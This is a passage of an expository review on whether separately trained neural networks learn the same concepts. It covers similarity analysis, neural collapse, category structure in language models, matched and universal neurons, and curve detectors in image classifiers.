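This proposal answers part of Fodor and Lepore's objection, because an extra neuron doesn't have to add an extra property. A network with three hidden neurons and one with ten can both have a cluster for red. The proposal also implies that the distance test is stricter than it needs to be. Shea considers a high correlation strong evidence that networks trained on the same samples share content, but he points out that two networks could have clusters with the same contents in different places and get a low score. Under this proposal, Townsend's smaller face networks could share a concept of each person despite the correlation of 0.07.

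In Shea's account, concepts are discrete in the sense that they form clusters. In its stronger version, all the points in a cluster count as the same, much as a computer reads every voltage below a threshold as 0. But he accepts that clusters may have vague boundaries, and that a finer description is needed when later layers respond to differences within a cluster. The colour experiments don't show how sharp the boundaries were. Laakso and Cottrell published tree diagrams in which samples of the same colour sat on neighbouring branches, but the method repeatedly joins the nearest points, so it would produce a tree even if the points were evenly spread.

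### Why similarity may not be enough

Churchland welcomed the colour experiments as a decisive answer to his critics. He also gave up the idea that each axis has its own meaning, and argued instead that content lies in the relations between points and in their causal links to the world. Fodor and Lepore were not persuaded, and replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999).

One of their objections is that similarity can't replace identity. If someone wants a diamond and believes that a certain shop sells diamonds, we can explain why they go there. The explanation fails if the belief is about something merely similar to a diamond, such as an imitation. Also, if networks A and B have the same concept, and B and C have the same concept, then A and C must too. Similarity doesn't carry over this way. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can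 be as low as 0.28. So there is no obvious score above which two networks have the same concept.

Fodor and Lepore also argued that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. The axes of an activation space are neurons, while the axes of a space of meanings would be properties such as hardness or weight. Matching activation spaces shows that two brains or networks are in similar states, but showing that those states mean similar things requires a further argument. Suppose two people agree about how hard, heavy and dark rocks are, but one of them also believes that rocks are alive. Fodor and Lepore doubted that the two share a concept of rock, however well their other beliefs about rocks match.

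Shea can reply that a cluster's samples, rather than its distances from other clusters, determine what it represents. This is a better answer than the correlation alone, but the result then depends on which samples the experimenter uses. A property that separates the clusters in one set of samples may not separate them in another.

### Matching distances from different properties

Neuroscientists now use the same kind of comparison, called representational similarity analysis, to relate brains to each other and to artificial networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that the correlation between two systems can be high even when they respond to different properties.

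They give the example of balloons and light bulbs, which are alike both in shape and in how they reflect light, and differ from dogs in both respects. To put numbers on this, suppose one network records only how round an object is and another records only how glossy it is:

| Object | Roundness | Glossiness |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Light bulb | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dog | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chrome statue of a dog | 0.0 | 1.0 |

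With the first three objects, the distances are identical in both networks and the correlation is 1. Adding the statue lowers it to −0.09, although neither network has changed. The score therefore depends on the chosen objects as well as the networks.

Dujmović and colleagues produced the same effect in a large image classifier. They trained one copy on ordinary pictures of ten kinds of object. For other copies, they added a single pixel to each picture, in a position that indicated its category. These copies learned to use only the pixel. They classified pictures perfectly when it was present and performed near chance when it was missing. For one of these copies, the researchers chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On pictures with the pixel, this copy was about as similar to the ordinary network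 as two ordinary networks were to each other. The similarity was low on pictures without the pixel, and much lower when the pixel positions did not mirror the ordinary network's distances.

A repeat of the test used recordings from the part of a macaque's visual cortex that responds to objects. A network that relied entirely on a small patch added to the pictures matched the monkey data as well as a network trained on ordinary pictures did.

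These pixels and patches were added deliberately to mislead, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that natural categories can create a similar problem. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships and aeroplanes in all three, so networks that rely on different properties could still have similar distances between these categories.

The sequential networks of Laakso and Cottrell may be an early example. They received only catalogue numbers, so they could not have responded to light, yet in the first experiment the distances between their activations were fairly similar to those in networks that did. If a blue sample were inserted among the reds in the catalogue, a sequential network would probably call it red, which would reveal the difference.

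## Image classifiers that gather each class around its mean

In the colour experiments, the shared labels accounted for part of the similarity between networks. In image classifiers trained for long enough, the labels determine almost the whole arrangement of classes in the last layer before the output. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) discovered this effect and named it neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. It is the clearest known case of networks forming prototypes.

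Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three designs on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to the photographs of ImageNet. Every class in a dataset had the same number of training images. The researchers continued training after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on these images. The loss can still fall at that stage because it also depends on how much probability the network assigns to the right answers, so the weights keep changing.

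### Four properties of a collapsed layer

Let h be the last-layer activation for a training image, μᵢ the average of h over class i, and μ the average over all classes. Let mᵢ = μᵢ − μ, which places the centre of all the classes at zero. The output layer has a list of weights wᵢ and a number bᵢ for each class, and the network chooses the class with the highest wᵢ · h + bᵢ. With C classes, training moves the network towards the following state:

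| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| All training images of a class have the same activation | h = μᵢ |
| The class means are equally spaced | ‖mᵢ‖ = ‖mⱼ‖ and cos(mᵢ, mⱼ) = −1/(C − 1) |
| The output weights line up with the class means | wᵢ = a · mᵢ, with the same a for every class |
| The network chooses the nearest class mean | the highest wᵢ · h + bᵢ belongs to the class with the smallest ‖h − μᵢ‖ |

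The networks get close to this state but do not quite reach it. Papyan and colleagues also proved that the last two properties follow from the first two if the output weights are the best possible for the activations they receive.

With three classes, the formula gives a cosine of −1/2, which is an angle of 120 degrees. The class means are the corners of an equilateral triangle, so we can draw them in a plane. Suppose that the output weights equal the means (a = 1), that every bᵢ is zero, and that a new photograph has the activation (0.2, 0.6):

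| Class | Mean and output weights | Score w · h | Distance to h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Dog | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Ship | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.62 | 1.62 |

The dog class has both the highest score and the nearest mean. The two rankings agree when the class means have equal lengths, because ‖h − m‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖m‖² − 2 m · h, and only the last term then differs between classes. Choosing the class with the nearest mean is the decision rule of a prototype model.

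Three classes are too few to test for equal spacing, however, since any three vectors of equal length that add up to zero are 120 degrees apart. Four classes could form a square, with means at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The cosines would then be 0 for neighbours and −1 for opposite corners, and their average would be −1/3, the same as for four equally spaced means. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proved that the average cosine for C classes always equals −1/(C − 1) when the centred means have equal lengths, and withdrew earlier claims that had relied on this average. Papyan and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how far each cosine was from −1/(C − 1). The average gap would be 0.44 for the square, but they found that it shrank towards zero.

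### Why the last layer recurs

Papyan and colleagues measured each network separately, but their result implies that any two fully collapsed networks with the same classes must arrange their class means in the same shape. With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, and rotating, reflecting and rescaling one such triangle can always line it up with another. The same is true of equally spaced means for any number of classes. Single neurons need not match, because the shape can face any way in activation space. Laakso and Cottrell's test would give a correlation of 1 for two such networks, as it would for colour networks that collapsed each colour to a single point.

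But we can learn very little about the classes from this match. The triangles still line up perfectly if we pair the cats in one network with the ships in the other. A baseline that shuffles the class means would therefore score as high as the real comparison, and so would a comparison with a network that sorts three kinds of flower. The only thing the two networks share about cats is that cats belong together, which they learned from the labels. A fully collapsed layer doesn't record that cats look more like dogs than like ships, or that one training photograph shows a more typical dog than another.

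Earlier layers can keep these differences, and two networks could reach the same triangle through different intermediate features. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) looked for such differences in small transformers, using an artificial language with two colours and four shapes. Each input contained an identification number and variants of a colour and a shape. For example, "768, dark red, small circle" had the label "red circle". The training treated the eight labels as unrelated. After 30 passes through the data, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar activations in the last layer. After 10,000 passes, this similarity had weakened in the largest network and the eight labels were closer to equal spacing. The shared attributes could remain visible in earlier layers, while the arrangement by label was generally strongest near the output.

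These results may explain why image classifiers trained on broad, artificial "superclasses" in earlier studies still had activations that reflected finer relations among subclasses. That finding seems to contradict neural collapse, but Zhao and colleagues suggest that the finer structure is temporary.

The collapse also occurs mainly on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a network whose activations collapsed for the training images but not for new ones. In several other settings, more collapse on the training images coincided with worse performance on new images. In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, the extra training raised accuracy on new images in 18 of 21 combinations of dataset and network design, but lowered it for two of the three ImageNet networks.

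### Unequal classes and next words

Equal spacing depends on the classes having equal numbers of training examples. When some labels are much more common than others, mathematical models of the last layer predict uneven spacing that depends on the label frequencies. The output weights of rare classes can merge, which researchers call minority collapse.

Language models are a harder case. They also classify, choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed vocabulary, but they have far too many classes for the class means to be equally spaced. A layer with d neurons has room for only d + 1 equally spaced points, just as a plane has room for three and ordinary space for four. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories with 29,233 different tokens, while the last layer had between 64 and 1,024 neurons. Some tokens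 were also much more common than others, and the right answer was often ambiguous. For example, a comma follows "Once upon a time" only about three-quarters of the time.

Even so, larger models and models trained for longer came closer to having some of the properties. Their class means were spread out more evenly, and they more often predicted the token with the nearest mean. By Wu and Papyan's measure, the spread within each class also shrank, but the output weights did not line up with the means.

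Abrahao found no such shrinkage in 14 pretrained models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Abrahao collected the activations that come just before each token and split their variation into three parts. Differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79–91% of the variation in all but one model. Differences between tokens in the same broad category made up 4–13%, and differences between the categories made up 4–12%. None of these shares changed consistently with model size.

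The two studies used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. Wu and Papyan divided the spread by the fourth power of the distance between means. If every activation becomes ten times larger, this measure falls by a factor of 100 even though the arrangement stays the same. Abrahao reports that a measure of this kind produced a false trend in an earlier version of the work. But the studies also used different models, and Wu and Papyan's learned from much simpler text.

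Collapse would also make a language model's predictions worse. "Dog" could be the next word after both "The vet examined the" and "He threw a stick for the", but "cat" is likely only after the first. The activations have to differ for the model to give "cat" different probabilities. Abrahao proved, for the simplest case of binary categories, that the spread cannot fall below a minimum set by how much the context reveals about which member of a category comes next.

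In the artificial language of Zhao and colleagues, the categories simply faded during training. In the Pythia family of models, however, the share of variation between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, fell to 5–7% by the middle of training, and then partly recovered in four of the six sizes. Language models therefore have something like prototypes, but most of the variation in their activations is around the prototypes rather than between them.

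### Discrete answers from continuous inputs

Photographs of cats and ships already differ, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between their activations comes from the data. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) used inputs with no gaps between them. Each input was a pair of angles, each free to take any value on its own circle. The network had to determine which half of its circle each angle was in and combine the two answers with a logical rule, such as "exactly one is in the upper half".

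For every pair of angles, Brandon and colleagues calculated how far the activation moves when an angle changes slightly. In the hidden layer, it moved a long way near the boundary between the two halves and hardly at all elsewhere. A single neuron can produce this effect. For example, a neuron might compute tanh(3 sin θ), where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Its value changes about 25 times as fast at 0° as at 45°. All the angles from 45° to 135° give values between 0.97 and 1, and the opposite quarter of the circle gives values between −1 and −0.97. Evenly spread inputs therefore end up mostly in two clumps, with the rest spread thinly between them.

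The hidden layer stretched the space at every boundary between halves, but the output stretched it only where the answer changed. Under the rule "both are in the upper half", for example, moving one angle across its boundary doesn't change the answer when the other is in the lower half. With two hidden layers and the "exactly one" rule, the first layer sorted the angles into halves and the second combined the results. Networks with one hidden layer did both steps at once, with a more complicated geometry, and were about as accurate. So two networks can give the same discrete answers without having the same discrete features in their hidden layers.

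The size of the starting weights also mattered. Networks that started with small weights ignored the irrelevant parts of the input and gave correct answers in a region of angles left out of training. The networks failed in that region when the starting weights were large, and their arrangement stayed close to the random initial one.

Brandon and colleagues also added noise to the angles during training. The more noise they added, the more gradual the boundary became, in line with the real uncertainty about which side an angle was on. Networks can therefore differ in how sharply they separate two categories. However, these networks were tiny and their tasks were artificial, so large classifiers may behave differently.

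### Whether language models' categories resemble human ones

A language model has to learn any categories such as "bird" or "furniture" from text, without labels. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with data from three classic psychology studies, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. They sorted each model's activations for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, then scored the agreement between the two groupings, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

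The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a model's representations of an item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared it with people's ratings of how typical the item is. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated the categories best matched people's ratings less well than the input embeddings did.

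Shani and colleagues concluded that language models compress categories more aggressively than people do and lose finer distinctions. Their evidence was that the models' clusters beat the human categories on a score that rewards simple groupings with little spread inside each group. But their clustering method looks for groups with little spread in the model's own activations, which gave the models' clusters an advantage. The typicality test is also questionable, because it compares a robin with the word "bird", which has its own uses and need not lie near the average bird that a prototype model would use.

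Researchers can also ask a model about typicality directly. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate how typical various items were of eight categories. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.69 with data from English speakers, 0.74 with data from French speakers, and only 0.17 with data from Portuguese speakers, though the Portuguese data came from children. The model had some help, because the prompt explained typicality and gave examples, but the result still suggests that a model can have information about typicality that the cosine between two word vectors doesn't capture.

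*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses SAEs to revisit the test of Shani and colleagues. It replaces the cosine with the overlap between the sets of latents active for each word, in models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. These sets were unstable, and the paper examines how adding an adjective to a noun can make latents disappear. A low overlap between "robin" and "bird" could therefore reflect a problem with the SAE rather than how the model represents birds.

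Language models also agree about the best example of a category, often more than people do. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, while "oak" made up 31% of first answers in an earlier survey of American students. In the 14 categories with full human data, the models' top answer received 75% of their votes on average, counting one vote per model, and the people's top answer received 34% of theirs. The two groups had the same top answer in only five categories.

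Shared answers don't prove that the models have the same features, and some of the agreement arises after the main training on text. In the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning on example responses raised the share of answers that matched the most common one from 23% to 54%. But the model partly had this preference before fine-tuning. When Parikh compared the probabilities it gave to about six popular answers per category, it ranked the most common one first in 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Word frequency doesn't explain the preference, since the models' favourite was the most frequent word among their answers in only 14 of the 96 categories.

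## Neurons matched one by one between separately trained networks

Two fully collapsed classifiers can have the same arrangement of classes even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other. A stricter test of recurrence is to look for single neurons in two networks that respond to the same inputs. Researchers first applied this test to image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, and later to language models with 30 billion weights.

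### Three ways to pair neurons

One runs the same inputs through both networks, records every neuron's value for each input, and computes the correlation between each neuron in one network and each neuron in the other. Suppose that two networks have three neurons each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The simplest rule pairs each neuron in A with its best match in B. This pairs both A1 and A2 with B1 and leaves B2 without a partner. A one-to-one assignment uses every neuron exactly once and maximizes the total correlation. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.8. The mutual nearest neighbours rule pairs two neurons only if each is the other's best match. It pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B3, but leaves A2 unpaired because A2's best match, B1, correlates more strongly with A1.

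Which neurons count as recurring therefore depends on the rule. If a neuron's best match must have a correlation above 0.5, A1 and A2 recur. If two neurons must be each other's best match, A1 and A3 recur, even though the correlation between A3 and B3 is only 0.3.

### Image classifiers that differ only in their seeds

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights. Each copy labelled between 58.6% and 58.9% of new ImageNet photographs correctly. The network had five convolutional layers, in which each neuron responds to the same small pattern at every position in the image. Li and colleagues computed the correlations between neurons' activations over all images and positions, and compared only neurons in the same layer.

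Some neurons in the first layer correlated almost perfectly with a neuron in the other network, while for others the best correlation was only about 0.3. The share of neurons with no correlation above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

One-to-one assignment often gave neurons much worse partners than the best-match rule did. Li and colleagues suggested that the networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same thing. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, the assignment has to pair the sixth with an unrelated neuron.

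A neuron without a partner could still correspond to a combination of neurons in the other network. To test this, the researchers predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, a prediction needed 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. The researchers concluded that the networks share small subspaces but not always the individual neurons that span them. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers could not tell whether the features differed or the fitting had failed.

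*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) defines two groups of neurons as matching if every neuron in each group equals a weighted sum of the neurons in the other, to within a chosen error. The next layer works with weighted sums, so it can get the same information from either group. In the tomato example, A's two neurons match B's two as a group but not one by one.

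To find the largest match, Wang and colleagues started with all the neurons in a layer of each network. They removed every neuron that the other network's remaining neurons could not reproduce, and repeated this until none were left to remove. They then looked for the smallest groups among the remaining neurons that still matched. If the networks had learned the same features neuron by neuron, each group would contain one neuron from each network.

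Wang and colleagues applied this to several image classifier designs, with five seeds for each. In most convolutional layers, the largest match contained few neurons, and in deep networks it was almost empty. Layers near the input and output sometimes matched better, which they attributed to the networks having the same images and correct answers. Even those layers contained very few small matching groups.

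This seems to contradict the shared subspaces that Li and colleagues found, but those came from the first two layers of one network design and did not have to meet a fixed error limit. The test Wang and colleagues used is also strict, because each neuron they remove leaves fewer to reproduce the rest. Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks had really learned different things or whether matching subspaces was the wrong measure.

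### Vision models trained for different tasks

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) looked for shared neurons in eight vision models that had much less in common. Some had learned from labels, some from images alone and one from captions. Three were image generators.

The researchers produced 1,600 images with a generator and ran them through the other models. For each image, they mapped how active each neuron was at each position, then computed the correlations between these maps. They kept a pair of neurons if each was among the other's five best matches, then grouped near-duplicates. This typically gave about 50 shared concepts for a set of models and images. For images of tench, a kind of fish, the concepts included the fish, a person's head and hand, shading and skin tone.

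The matches also worked on a different kind of image. The researchers recorded how a photograph of a dog activated the matched neurons in a recognition model, then searched for an input to a cat generator that would activate the partner neurons in the same way. The generator produced a cat in the dog's pose.

Several of the models never saw labels, so shared labels can't explain these matches, though they might explain those in the colour experiments. But *Rosetta Neurons* compared recognition models through the generator, counting two of them as sharing a concept if each had a neuron that matched the same generator neuron. Those two neurons might not have matched each other well.

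### The few universal neurons in GPT-2

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used 100 million tokens of text to compare neurons in the MLP layers of five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their random seeds. MLP layers are the parts of a transformer that apply a nonlinearity to each neuron separately.

With tens of thousands of candidates, a neuron may have a fairly good match by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore took each neuron in one copy and found its highest correlation with any neuron in another copy. From this they subtracted a baseline, the neuron's highest correlation with any of a set of random mixtures of the other copy's neurons. The difference would be about zero if single neurons matched no better than random mixtures. They averaged the difference over the other four copies and called a neuron universal if the average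 was above 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average best match of 0.8 and an average baseline of 0.2 would pass, but one with 0.6 and 0.3 would not.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M, and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. These figures depend heavily on the threshold, which Gurnee and colleagues saw no principled way to choose. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison on copies of GPT-2 small three-quarters of the way through training. They counted 11.3% of neurons as universal with a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6.

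The universal neurons were often easy to interpret. The most common kind responded to a particular word or piece of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Other neurons responded to a comma in the previous token, to the position in the text, to plurals, to medical writing or to places in Canada.

Some neurons are easier to describe by their effect on the output. One raised the probability that the next token would be a year between 1700 and 2050, and others lowered the probability of a group of tokens. In all five copies, neurons that raised probabilities became more common after the middle of the network, and neurons that lowered them became much more common at the very end. One neuron in the last layer made the model less certain about the next token but mostly kept the candidates in the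 same order.

Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally took large values, whereas the inputs to the nonlinearity in other neurons typically followed a bell curve. The neurons that recur are therefore more discrete than the rest, in the sense of being either on or off.

### How the number of shared neurons grows with model size

GPT-2 small had a higher share of universal neurons than GPT-2 medium, so Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether such neurons become rarer in larger models. They could not test this, because training several copies of a large model is expensive. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, instead compared existing models of similar size from different families, such as OPT-30B and Qwen2.5-32B. The language models had from about 100 million to 30 billion weights, and the vision models from about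 80 million to 5 billion. For vision, the researchers matched each recognition model with an image generator on 50,000 generated images.

Different language models split text into different tokens. For example, one might split "rainbows" into "rain", "bow" and "s", and another into "rainbow" and "s". Dravid and colleagues split the text only where both models had a boundary, which here gives "rainbow" and "s", and averaged the first model's activations for "rain" and "bow". They then computed the correlation between every MLP neuron in one model and every MLP neuron in the other, regardless of layer, over about 10 million tokens. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron, and set no minimum correlation.

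The number of matches R followed a power law in the number of neurons N:

R = c · N^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision models, so larger models share more neurons but a smaller fraction of the total. For example, suppose that two models with 40,000 neurons each share 2,000 of them (5%). Two models with 400,000 neurons each would then share about 6,300 (1.6%) if α is 0.5, or about 10,000 (2.5%) if α is 0.7.

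The researchers used two null baselines. The first used untrained networks, which had few matches, and the number didn't grow consistently with network size. The second used the trained networks but shuffled the text positions for one of them. This left only about 20 to 100 matches, again with no consistent trend. The growth in matches between trained networks therefore doesn't come merely from having more candidates to choose from.

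Larger models often see more text in training, which could also affect the number of matches. To control for this, Dravid and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their seeds and had seen the same amount of text:

| Weights | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after 300 billion tokens | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
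| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The largest model has 32 times as many neurons as the smallest but only ten times as many matches. Across all five sizes, the number of matches grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.68. The exponent had settled near that value after about 50 billion tokens of training. Before that, the counts rose and fell. The largest model had 9,770 matches after 2 billion tokens and 3,787 after 21 billion.

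The table also shows that the share of neurons counted as matching depends heavily on the matching rule. Gurnee and colleagues counted 1.3% of the neurons in Pythia-160M as universal, while counting mutual nearest neighbours gives 8.6% for a model of the same size.

The evidence for an exact power law is weaker than the evidence that the share falls. Some curves, such as the one for Pythia and GPT-2, have only three model sizes, and a straight line on a logarithmic plot can easily come close to three points. The vision model DINOv3 is also an exception, because it showed no steady growth in matches, unlike its predecessor DINOv2. DINOv3's training keeps some statistics of its intermediate activations close to their values from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how its neurons represent features.

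### A model of limited capacity

To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues assume that a network has more features than neurons, as in superposition. The network can give some features a neuron mostly to themselves, but has to mix the others. They rank the features by how useful each is for reducing the loss, and assume that the r-th feature has importance r^(−β), with β greater than 1.

The isolation s of a feature measures how clearly it appears in its best neuron. It is the variation that the feature causes in that neuron divided by the variation from everything else. They assume that training maximises the sum over all features of

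r^(−β) · log(1 + s)

while the total isolation stays within a budget proportional to N. Because of the logarithm, making a blurred feature clearer is worth more than making a clear one even clearer. The best allocation is

s = (K/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff K, and zero for the rest. In large networks, K grows in proportion to N^(1/β).

Two networks mix the less important features in different ways, which adds unrelated noise to their neurons. If a feature has isolation s in both networks, the correlation between the neurons that best represent it in each network is s/(1 + s). These neurons can be matched only if s is high enough.

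Suppose β = 2, K = 100, and a match requires an isolation of at least 3 (a correlation of 0.75). Feature 50 has an isolation of (100/50)² − 1 = 3, so the first 50 features have matching neurons. With ten times as many neurons, K rises to about 314, and the first 157 features have matches. Feature 50's isolation rises from 3 to about 38, and its correlation from 0.75 to 0.97.

In this model, the number of matches grows as N^(1/β), so exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between 2 and about 1.4. This is a weak test, because one can choose β to fit any exponent below 1. The model also assumes that both networks have roughly the same ranked list of features, so it isn't evidence that the features are shared. It can explain why shared features don't always produce matching neurons.

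### Shared neurons become more selective

The model also predicts that as networks grow, the shared neurons will become more selective and the others will remain mixtures. This prediction doesn't depend on counting matches.

For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how selectively a neuron's output weights line up with a few tokens. Average selectivity rose with model size for shared neurons but stayed near zero for others. For vision models, they used GPT-5.4 to judge whether a single visual feature explained the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron. The share of neurons judged to have such a feature grew among matched neurons and shrank among unmatched ones. To check this method, they had GPT-5.4 predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. Its accuracy was 79%, compared with 50% for guessing.

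The shared neurons also became more specialised as Pythia models got larger, with the passages that activated them most strongly coming increasingly from code and mathematics. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B responded to the programming language JavaScript. When the researchers ranked functions in six programming languages by how strongly they activated this neuron, the top of the list was almost entirely JavaScript. The ranking scored 0.98 for picking out JavaScript, where 1 is perfect, while the ranking for an unmatched neuron that had also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09. This is only one case, and whether neurons in general each represent one thing remains disputed.

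Shared neurons also matter for the model's predictions. Dravid and colleagues zeroed the 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M that had partners in GPT-2, which harmed predictions much more than zeroing the same number of other neurons in the same layers. Nandan and colleagues had earlier found that universal neurons also mattered more than others in GPT-2 small, especially in the first layer.

### Features spread over several neurons

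Two networks can share all their features even if only a few per cent of their neurons match. Suppose network A has 16 independent features, each with its own neuron. Network B has the same features, but each of its 16 neurons responds equally strongly to all of them, with a different combination of plus and minus signs for each neuron. Every correlation between a neuron in A and a neuron in B can then be 0.25 or −0.25. No neuron would pass a threshold of 0.5, even though no information is lost, as in the tomato example.

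Such thorough mixing is unlikely in MLP layers, where the nonlinearity makes the neuron axes special. But milder mixing would still hide a feature from this method, and Li and colleagues needed small groups of neurons for their predictions, which suggests that such mixing happens. Matching by mutual nearest neighbours can also miss features that have their own neurons. If one network has three near-identical neurons for a word and the other has one, at most one of the three can be matched.

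A high correlation can also hide differences. Suppose a neuron in one network responds to "red" and "chess", and a neuron in another responds to "red" and "violin". If red things are common in the data and chess and violins are rare, the correlation will be close to 1. Gurnee and colleagues considered a similar explanation for the many near-duplicate neurons within a single model, which may respond to the same common features but different rarer ones.

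All of these language-model comparisons leave out the residual stream and the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. Dravid and colleagues warn against treating the shared neurons as everything that two models have in common. Gurnee and colleagues proposed repeating the comparison with SAE latents instead of neurons.

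## Curve, car and dog detectors, and whether a neuron stands for one thing

Counting matching neurons doesn't show what they represent. A group at OpenAI instead spent thousands of hours examining single neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew three claims from this work, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions, which are often single neurons. The second is that weights connect features into circuits that people can read as algorithms. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form across networks and tasks.

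Their simplest circuit detects curves. Some neurons in a fairly early layer, 3b, respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers, through a 5 × 5 grid of weights for each pair of neurons. When both neurons in a pair respond to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron activates when the earlier one detects short pieces of curve along an arc. Earlier neurons that detect the opposite orientation have negative weights along that arc and suppress the later neuron. To check this explanation, the researchers set the weights of such a circuit by hand, and their version behaved much like the original.

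They also found high-low frequency detectors, which they hadn't expected. These respond to image patches with fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. This probably helps the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

Olah and colleagues showed both kinds of detector in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen some of these low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places. But they gave no count or null baseline, and described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They did not think that correlations between neurons would settle the question, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would correlate strongly while representing different things. They wanted researchers to establish what a feature is in each network, then check that the same weights connect it to the same neighbours.

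### Separate neurons for a continuous range

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten of the curve neurons in layer 3b. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and its activation falls off in a bell shape as the curve turns away from that orientation. Together, the ten cover the full 360 degrees of orientation. Simple drawings of curves could raise a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

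Suppose the ten neurons are evenly spaced, 36 degrees apart, and that a neuron centred on orientation p responds to a curve at orientation θ with strength exp(−(θ − p)²/800). A curve at 12 degrees produces a response of 0.84 in the neuron centred on 0 degrees, 0.49 in the one centred on 36, and 0.06 or less in the others. At 20 degrees, the same two neurons respond with 0.61 and 0.73. The ratio between the two responses determines the exact angle, so ten separate neurons can represent any orientation in a continuous range.

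A second network could have curve neurons centred on 18 degrees, 54 degrees and so on, halfway between those of the first, and represent orientation just as well. Over evenly spread curves, none of its neurons would have an exact copy in the first network, but each would have a correlation of 0.77 with two different neurons there. Whether the individual neurons count as recurring depends on the correlation threshold used, though the family as a whole clearly recurs.

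The real family of curve detectors is less regular, with two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations it covers. "Double curve" neurons, which each respond to two quite different orientations, partly fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the network's early layers and found latents for curves at orientations that had no neuron of their own. An SAE also split a double curve neuron mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. In further SAEs trained with a higher penalty on activity, the double latent was weaker and the two single ones were stronger.

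So the network has information about curves that isn't captured by a list of its neurons. It is less clear that the new latents correspond to separate curve detectors in the network. An SAE has to divide a continuous range into some number of latents. If it has more latents than the layer has neurons, it could place a few in the gaps between the curve neurons even if the network has no separate detectors there. Gorton called the work "a very early report" and presented examples rather than a systematic count.

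### A car among the dog neurons

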